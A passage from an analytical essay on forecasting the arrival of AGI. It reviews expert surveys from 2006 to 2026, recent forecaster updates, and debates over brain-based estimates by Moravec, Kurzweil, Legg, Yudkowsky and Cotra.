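Mathematics is the strongest case outside games. In July 2025 the best model failed about 95% of the time on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level problems. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version by September 2026. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI says the results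 without Lean proofs could contain errors. A checked proof is correct but may not be important, and mathematicians have had only a day to read the manuscripts.

AI companies also report that their models do not yet run AI research alone. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction, while "people still set our research priorities". A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. Both companies benefit from looking advanced,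 which makes their admissions that people are still needed more convincing than their percentages.

Today's systems do not meet Bostrom's standard. Models probably exceed the best people in parts of mathematics, but no one has a good test for general wisdom. The Turing test experiments show some social skill, but small talk between strangers takes far less of it than negotiating a treaty or running a company.

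### Why mathematics came before housework

*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that, after chess, machines would match people in "more common skills" as general-purpose computers grew faster. Instead, machines reached expert level in the uncommon skills of mathematics and programming before they could reliably tidy a room. Moravec's robot timetable also had the order backwards, because it put abstract reasoning last.

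Moravec partly foresaw this. In *Mind Children* he observed that adults' intellectual tasks are easier for computers than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He compared human abilities to a landscape that advancing computers would gradually flood, with theorem proving and chess in the foothills and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. But computers could hold ordinary conversations earlier than this ranking implied. He did not foresee that a program could learn to reason and converse from text without first having the abilities of a lizard or a monkey.

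One reason for the difference is that some results can be checked automatically. Suppose a model proves a theorem in only 10% of its attempts, but a computer can recognise a correct proof. Twenty independent attempts then have a 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the failures waste only computing time. The same checks supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. A robot usually cannot discard its failures, which may do damage such as breaking plates. If it gets each step of a chore right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a chore of 100 steps only 0.99^100, or 37%, of the time.

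Robots also have no training data comparable to the internet's supply of text. People have written down many proofs and programs, but hardly anyone records how hard their fingers press when they fold a shirt. Robots can practise in simulation, which is fast and cheap, but simulated cloth and wet dishes don't behave quite like real ones.

### Whether AGI has arrived

Those who think AGI is here have a reasonable argument. A single system can now converse, write software, prove theorems and learn an unfamiliar game, and very few people can do all of that. A person who cannot draw architectural plans still counts as generally intelligent, so a poor score on the Remote Labor Index should not disqualify a machine. Lacking a body should not disqualify it either, if the question is about intellect. On this view, critics keep raising their standards because machines keep meeting the earlier ones.

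One objection to calling today's systems human-level is that a good human worker is dependable and keeps learning. Someone who starts an office job as a beginner can usually do it alone after a few months. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it depends on notes and supporting software to carry lessons from one task to the next. It also still needs supervision on long projects. Expansión's article *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's claims, disputed in September that Astra was AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Astra had nearly completed on one harness, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

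In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that he expected sceptics to deny that AGI had arrived. They do, but they would say the same if it had not arrived, so their denial is no evidence either way. The complaint that sceptics keep moving the standards is only partly fair. Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block were already arguing around 1980, long before any program could pass as a person, that a machine could imitate conversation without understanding it.

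Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Current systems can do a large share of the everyday tasks that Legg's minimal AGI requires, though not reliably enough to work unsupervised for weeks. By that definition, AGI is close and arguably here in part. By Nilsson's it is some way off, and by Moravec's it requires robots that nobody has built. Temtsin and colleagues note that Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed over what AGI meant in a $13 billion contract. Kapor and Kurzweil avoided this problem by agreeing 27 years in advance on a procedure for settling their bet.

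## How expert opinion moved between 2006 and 2026

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had thought for years about the dates they forecast. Polls show what other people in and around the field expected, although the early polls were small and mostly reached people at a particular conference.

### Small polls, 2006 to 2013

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the workshop that launched the field. Attendees answered an informal poll on when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% of respondents said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen. Nobody knows how many people answered. Many were probably students, and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness, which would make them more likely to answer "never". Veterans of the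 original workshop also disagreed. John McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056, while Oliver Selfridge did not expect it by then.

Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at the AGI-09 conference, which attracted people who were trying to build general intelligence. The median respondent gave a machine a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040. These respondents were a different group from those polled in 2006 and were answering an easier question, so the result doesn't show that opinion had shifted. At the Oxford conference of January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 answers. The median date was 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence and 2150 for a 90% chance.

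In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked four groups by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among the 72 respondents from AGI conferences, 2048 among the 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both the 26 members of the Greek AI society and the 29 who were among the hundred most-cited AI researchers. The overall median was 2040, largely because the AGI group was the biggest. The mean was 2081 because a minority gave very late dates. Both figures leave out the seven people who said the chance would never reach 50%.

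Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience got 42%, artificial neural networks 40%, and whole brain emulation 29%. Krizhevsky's team had only just won the ImageNet competition with a neural network. Many of these respondents evidently shared the forecasters' hope that the software would come from brain science.

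Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2016, thought that only the most-cited group was a proper sample of AI scientists. In the other polls, most participants worked in other fields or were AGI enthusiasts, or the pollsters had chosen them without an objective standard. He also suspected that Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware extrapolations had influenced the experts' answers. If he was right, the similar dates in the polls are not independent support for those extrapolations.

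Some senior researchers remained doubtful. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a 2016 poll in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. Of those who replied, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Superintelligence in this sense is a much higher standard than doing most jobs as well as a typical worker.

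### The large surveys

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a much larger group for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Each gave three points on a probability curve for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the strict standard that covers every task. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% by 2025 and 50% in 2061.

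In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 296 new respondents and got a date of 2060 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They also asked 49 people who had taken part in 2016 the original question again. The group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could easily be chance.

In 2022 Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed 738 researchers and found almost no change. Its report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gives a date of 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), based on answers from October 2023, gives 2047, twelve or thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This time the date was 2042, according to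 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, polls a standing panel of experts. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction. If an expert gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and half of that falls before 2050, the expert's chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, so the median without that assumption is later.

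| Poll | Respondents | What was to arrive | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Unknown | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | None recorded; 82% said after 2056 or never |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all groups | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
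| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 29 | The same | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | The same | 2042 |
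| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | Better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |

Every date in the table falls between 2040 and 2061, which suggests that expert opinion has stayed near mid-century for most of the twenty years. Mid-century has come much closer in that time. A researcher who said 2061 in 2016 put human-level AI 45 years away, while the 2024 respondents put it 18 years away.

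### Why the dates are hard to compare

Part of the apparent stability comes from changes in the question. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would match a typical worker in most professions, but Grace and colleagues asked about every task and also required machines to be cheaper than workers. They deliberately made the definition stricter and noted that earlier polls should therefore have produced earlier dates. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that they did, with medians from 2035 to 2050, compared with 2057 for the most comparable answer in 2016.

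The best measure of how much the definition matters comes from a survey that asked the same people about two standards. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent saw an even chance that within 25 years AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that within 50 years it would be able to automate 99%, so the stricter standard doubled the expected time.

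On that evidence, the 2019 survey should have produced a much earlier date than the 2016 one, because Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about AI that could do only 90% of tasks, but the date hardly changed. Either researchers had become more pessimistic in those three years, as the answers from the 49 returning participants might suggest, or many respondents answer with a general idea of human-level AI in mind and pay little attention to the exact definition.

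The samples changed as well. Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74, so a different mix of countries could move the combined date by years. In 2023, AI Impacts widened its sample from two publication venues to six. That may account for some of the change from 2059 to 2047, but probably not most of it, since the 2024 survey used six venues again and the date moved another five years earlier.

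Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, half the rate of 2016. The survey team also thought it had reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws names from. Employees there have seen more of the newest systems than other researchers have, and they have more reason to believe their work will succeed.

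Wording made the largest difference. In 2016 the team asked some participants about all human occupations instead of all tasks. Jobs are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the combined forecast was 122 years away for occupations and 45 for tasks. Different people answered the two versions, so no participant had to reconcile the two dates.

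The plain medians show the same problem. When asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, respondents put HLMI 40 years away and the automation of all occupations 90 years away. They put the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher, 50 years away, which is later than HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task. When asked instead for the probability within 20 years, they gave HLMI 10% and the automation of all occupations 0.01%, a thousandfold difference.

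AI Impacts also found that people gave later forecasts when the question named a year and asked for a probability. Respondents who chose their own year for a 50% chance of HLMI typically said 40 years. Those who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years typically said 30%. Grace and colleagues had no good reason to prefer either version, so they averaged the two to get 2061, which is less precise than it looks.

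The gap between the forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation rose from 77 years in the 2016 survey to 105 in 2022, then fell to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Respondents in 2024 put the automation of every occupation at 2098. According to Portfolio, the survey team could not say why the gap is so large. One plausible reason is that participants who got the occupations question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and so had concrete difficulties in mind, while "every task" is easier to accept without thinking of obstacles.

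News reports usually give only the earlier date, 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 answers and recommends pooling both questions. Pooling is fairer to what the respondents said, but not many of them would recognise a date between 2047 and 2116 as their own. The gap is better read as evidence that most researchers have no settled view of when human-level AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues designed the whole questionnaire to take 12 minutes, which left respondents little time to form one.

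### How the near-term predictions turned out

The 2016 respondents also dated 32 narrower achievements, and they expected 20 of them within ten years. Those ten years are now over. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it within a year by choosing to try. This is a generous standard, and it leaves some room for argument about the results:

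| Achievement | Date for a 50% chance, as of 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Missed |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | About 2022 | Close in 2019, but not on these terms |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | About three years early |
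| Drive a truck better than a person | 2027 | Driverless trucks on a few routes |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Not yet |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | About 25 years early |

The Putnam forecast was the worst of these. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. Respondents had expected machines to do original mathematical research even later, in about 2059. By this they meant routinely choosing theorems and proving them well enough for top journals. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 may turn out to show that a machine can do this.

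Such predictions can be hard to grade, as the one about StarCraft was. By late 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But it received information directly from the game instead of watching the screen, and DeepMind never showed that it could beat the very best players half the time. DeepMind then moved on to other problems, so nobody found out how soon a program could have met the prediction's exact terms.

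Overall, researchers' forecasts were too late for mathematics and too early for household robots. Moravec made the same mistake about the order of progress. A respondent who had known in 2016 how both would turn out might not have changed the date for HLMI much, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, so the slowest task determines the date.

Researchers revised their narrow predictions as evidence came in. Language models improved noticeably between 2016 and 2019, and the predicted date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, by Zhang and colleagues' method of combining answers. But the predicted date for human-level AI did not move, so respondents do not seem to have derived it from their dates for the narrower tasks that make it up.

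More recent predictions also look too cautious. In 2023, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Some models now complete half of METR's software tasks that take a person 16 hours, and these models can very probably do both already.

In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast METR's time horizon at a success rate of 80%. The record then was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. METR had reported in January that its 50% horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, so the experts were assuming a sharp slowdown that had not yet appeared in the data. The experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the superforecasters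 by 2028 and the public by 2037.

### Forecasts of 2030 and sooner

Forecasters who follow AI closely now give much earlier dates than survey respondents do. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. To qualify, that system must pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car. The median for a weaker version without the robotics requirement was August 2028.

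The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives even earlier dates. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The group defines this roughly as an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers.

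Less than three months later, they changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

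That is important news if METR is right, but METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure between 1.3 and 3. The forecasters checked their conclusion with several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these assume that a recent trend will continue, and some rely on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues say they do not yet know why their model was wrong. It is hard to have much confidence in a model that failed so badly in three months, even though they corrected it promptly and in public.

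Three differences explain much of the gap between these dates and the surveys. Professional AI forecasters have spent far more time on the question than researchers filling in a 12-minute form. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to make a career of forecasting it. Müller and Bostrom's polls showed a similar pattern, with AGI enthusiasts giving earlier dates than the other groups. Finally, forecasters and survey respondents are not always predicting the same event, since an AI that can replace AI researchers may not be able to do physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

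The latest large survey is also old, since its respondents answered in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek published its method for training models to reason. A newer poll suggests that opinion may have moved a long way since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it by about 2031.

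This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the definition excludes physical work. The respondents also seem unsure how AGI would happen, since 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Still, only 4% called it impossible, compared with 41% who answered "never" to the harder question in 2006. A large survey in 2026 would show whether most researchers now agree with the specialists.

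### People who changed their minds

Surveys rarely record why experts changed their forecasts, but some well-known researchers have explained why they changed theirs. In March 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. In May, after leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years "without much confidence".

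Hinton changed his mind because he concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's. He had spent decades looking for the brain's equivalent of backpropagation, assuming that the brain's method was better. But GPT-4 stored far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. Many copies of a digital model can also learn from different data and pool what they learn by sharing their weights, which people cannot do.

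Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind more painfully. He had long thought human-level AI was very distant, possibly centuries away, and in 2022 he still described GPT-3 as clueless. In a podcast interview a year later, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon far surpass people. His theory of the mind relied on loops, in which a system perceives and represents itself, whereas a language model passes signals through its layers in only one direction to produce each word. He had not thought that anything so simple could write as these models did, and he began to wonder whether human thought was less complex than he had believed.

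Both men changed their minds within months of the large shift in the surveys. They were reacting to what the models could do, not to a hardware trend or a discovery in neuroscience.

Bostrom has moved in both directions. After the cautious postscript of 2008, he reported the results of his polls with Müller in *Superintelligence* (2014) and said he thought the respondents had given too little probability to late dates. In recent interviews he has said that nobody can now rule out even very short timelines. He has generally avoided naming a single year, so it is hard to say how much his forecast has changed.

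Legg has given 2028 as his even-odds date since 2011, although he now applies it to minimal AGI. Keeping that date is in effect a revision, because the passing years alone would have moved the median of his 2009 curve to about 2031. Either he has seen enough progress to offset that delay, or he is now predicting something easier than he was in 2009.

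## Whether forecasting from the brain was a sound method

By late 2026 many specialists expected AGI within a few years, close to the dates that Kurzweil and Legg chose long before. That agreement does not show that their method was good, since a bad method can still produce a good date. They estimated the brain's computing power and predicted when computers would match it, an approach that critics have called unsound for years. Some pointed to the poor record of earlier AI predictions, and others argued that the method leaves out most of what determines when AGI will arrive.

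### The record of earlier predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. The dates took different forms, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster assigned a 50% chance, or the median of a group's predictions. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something short of human level, he used that date unchanged.

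Expert predictions were often fifty years apart, but they also clustered. Experts placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of their 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of their 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 had similar time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no more skill than amateurs. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of it. They therefore rejected the popular jibe that people date AI to the end of their own lives so that it can save them.

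The comparison of experts with amateurs rested on a mistake. In 2016 AI Impacts examined the spreadsheet and found that the column used for the comparison recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by field, people working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

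The bunching matters more here, because a forecast made in 2005 for 2029 deserves little attention if forecasters always put AI about twenty years away. But two-thirds of the experts' predictions were not bunched around twenty years, and neither were most of the forecasts based on the brain. Moravec looked 40 to 50 years ahead and Bostrom 36. Only Kurzweil, at 24 years, and Legg, at 16 to 19, fit the pattern, and they have hardly changed their dates since, as they would have had to do to keep AI twenty years away.

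Other forecasters did push their dates back. In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, 24 years later. Muehlhauser (2016) gives this example in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, where he examined whether AI researchers had overpromised so often that people should discount new forecasts. He found only one period of widespread optimism about human-level AI, from about 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which were programs for narrow commercial jobs. One of them configured customers' computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

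Even the early optimism was less uniform than people remember. Simon's claim that machines would soon be capable of any work a man can do comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. He expected them to keep some rough manual work, some jobs operating machines such as earthmovers, and some face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

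Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. People in a close-knit group influence one another, so the collection contains far fewer independent opinions than entries. This makes any pattern in the dates less meaningful, including the bunching at around twenty years.

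Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions allow a more direct test, since *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists many for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 correct. Volunteers later recruited by Armstrong judged fewer than half of them true or mostly true. Volunteers who marked the predictions for 2019 rated more than half false. Many of these predictions concerned how people would use technology, so the scores are weak evidence about his brain estimates, but they suggest that he tends to expect new technology too soon and judges his own record leniently.

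Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to expect inaccurate forecasts, regardless of how accurate past ones were. Experts do well at tasks that they repeat often, that give quick feedback and that they can break into parts. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive gets no feedback for decades. Forecasting from the brain is a little better than intuition by these standards, because it splits the problem into parts, and anyone can check some of them in the meantime, such as the speed of supercomputers.

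Armstrong and Sotala distinguished grind, meaning steady work whose length people can estimate, from insight, which nobody can schedule. For example, no mathematician can say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who expects AI when computers reach a certain speed treats the whole problem as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that these forecasts often left out any argument that AI needs no new insight. This criticism is a little harsh on Moravec and Bostrom, who did offer arguments about the software, but neither could turn them into a number of years.

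### What a date depends on

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the complaint more precise. He co-founded the Singularity Institute and had argued about AI dates since he was a teenager, when he made some bad forecasts himself. In 1999 he thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human level. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, so most of what they say in it is his version of their views.

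He argues that the date depends on the available computing power, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. In symbols, human-level AI becomes possible in the first year t when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t)),

where C is the computing power available, K is knowledge, and R is the computing power that people with that knowledge would need. Forecasters can plot C. Nobody has a graph of K, and nobody knows the function R. The brain supplies one value, the computing power that evolution's design happens to use, and Yudkowsky thinks that engineers will build minds so differently that this value is no guide.

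R could vary enormously. People who knew nothing about minds could in principle repeat evolution on a computer, which one estimate from around 2006 put at about 10^43 operations in total. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that would let someone build AI on a home computer from 1995.

He compares computing power with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks that matching the brain's computation is the same mistake, and that it seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because researchers have found that more computing improves AI systems in a regular way, whereas extra watts help only if they power extra computing. Computing is therefore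 the right kind of quantity to follow, but this regular improvement does not show how much computing an AI system would need to match a person.

The best defence of Moravec is Yudkowsky's argument on his behalf that even a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only about ten years. This defence works as long as the error is no larger than a thousandfold. Better neuroscience cannot guarantee that, because the missing information is about what engineers will know rather than about the brain.

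### Replies to Yudkowsky

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman, who had also questioned Legg's forecast in 2009, defended the emphasis on hardware. He wrote that progress in AI depends on computing, research effort and time, and that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude while research effort had grown by only a few. Another commenter objected that even a workforce of constant size keeps making discoveries, so slow growth in the number of researchers does not mean slow growth in knowledge.

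Experiments with old and new chess programs gave evidence that both hardware and algorithms mattered. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the same win to less than a thousandth, so hardware had contributed more. But the old program could not reach the standard of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware. Better algorithms had mattered largely because they let programs make good use of bigger computers.

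Commenters also disputed what Moravec had predicted. Yudkowsky said that Moravec had wrongly forecast strong AI for about 2010. Several readers replied that 2010 was Moravec's date for the hardware only, and one quoted "human equivalence in 40 years" from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which means 2028. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have changed his argument between 1988 and 1998, once the earlier date had begun to look unlikely, but the 40-year forecast was already in the 1988 book.

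The dispute matters because Yudkowsky subtitled his essay "The Trick That Never Works". If Moravec meant 2028 or later, the essay's first example of a failed forecast has not yet failed. One commenter added that the claim that the method never works needs a comparison with another method, and that forecasts based on the brain had done fairly well against the alternatives.

Yudkowsky also had a psychological explanation for such forecasts. He cites Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that people always put AI thirty years away. Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast fits this pattern, with a median of about 2050. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, report that forecasts on Metaculus have shortened from 50 years to five. If people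 chose thirty years simply because it sounds reasonable, they would presumably still be choosing it.

Yudkowsky's own guesses about technology have had mixed results. He suspected that a GPT-type network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Networks of that type have improved much further, though the later ones were also trained with reinforcement learning. He gave mixture of experts, in which each input uses only part of the network, as an example of an idea that might make training cheaper, but said he did not expect it to go anywhere. He was wrong about that technique, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, but right that researchers would find cheaper methods than the ones forecasters were extrapolating.

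### Brain-sized computers and capable AI

Broadly capable AI appeared around the time brain-scale hardware became affordable. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022, the same year as ChatGPT, and was the first single chip whose speed in 16-bit arithmetic roughly reached Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. A $999 graphics card reached Moravec's lower estimate in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

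The match extends to training. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 operations in the time a person takes to grow up and learn a profession. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 (6 × 37 billion active weights × 14.8 trillion tokens). Language models became useful for a wide range of work as the computing used to train them passed the amount a brain does in those thirty years.

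Moravec's defenders can reasonably call this a vindication. In 1998 he expected affordable hardware of this power in the 2020s and thought that AI would improve as researchers got better machines, while many of his colleagues thought human-level AI would take centuries. His reasoning also partly held up. Backpropagation had existed since the 1980s and became powerful once computers were large enough. A network may have to be within a few orders of magnitude of a brain before it can learn as broadly as one, which would explain why AI advanced when such hardware arrived.

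Legg combined the hardware trend with a guess that machine learning would supply the algorithms, and his dates still look reasonable. But in 2009 he thought hardware was already nearly sufficient, so the much larger computers built since then support Moravec's argument better than his.

One argument that the forecasts were lucky is that a forecaster could choose from many brain estimates and machines. Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10^13 to 10^17, and at one doubling every 18 months those four orders of magnitude spread the date over twenty years. The choice of machine matters as much, since supercomputers reached Moravec's figure twenty years before the $999 card did, and the card is still far short of Kurzweil's. With so many combinations, one was likely to give a date close to AI's arrival, whenever that came.

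The text and money needed for training also happened to become available at the same time as the chips. By 2020 people had put a huge amount of text on the internet, and soon afterwards companies were willing to spend billions of dollars on training. Without the text or the money, the same chips would have produced much weaker AI, and nobody could have predicted either from the size of the brain.

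The method also did worst on vision and movement, where it should have done best. Moravec based his estimate on the retina and on robot vision, so machines ought to have matched animals at seeing and moving before they matched people at mathematics, but robots still struggle in ordinary homes. Yudkowsky argues that if human engineers could match evolution once they had as much computing power as it used, supercomputers should already have been much better at matching a spider's agility and vision.

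Moravec deserves credit for seeing that AI needed far more computing power and would improve as it got more. It is less clear that he could estimate from the brain how much was needed. The evidence is one loosely measured coincidence, which would look about as good if the true requirement were ten times higher or lower.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy produced the most careful forecast of this kind. She estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Instead of estimating how fast a computer must be to run a mind, as Moravec had, she estimated how much computing it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, and then how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make that training affordable.

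She estimated the training requirement by taking a weighted average of several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computing that a person's brain does while they grow up. The highest was the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, more than 10^40 operations, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Another started from the size of the human genome. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which were based on training an artificial network about as large as a brain.

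Yudkowsky quotes two of the central figures, a network that performs 10^16 operations per second and 10^13 rounds of training. If each round covers one second of the network's activity, training takes

10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 operations.

A system learning to manage long projects may have to work much longer before it finds out whether it has done well. If each round lasts a day, or 86,400 seconds, the total rises to about 10^34. Cotra considered rounds lasting from seconds to years, and her weighted average gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

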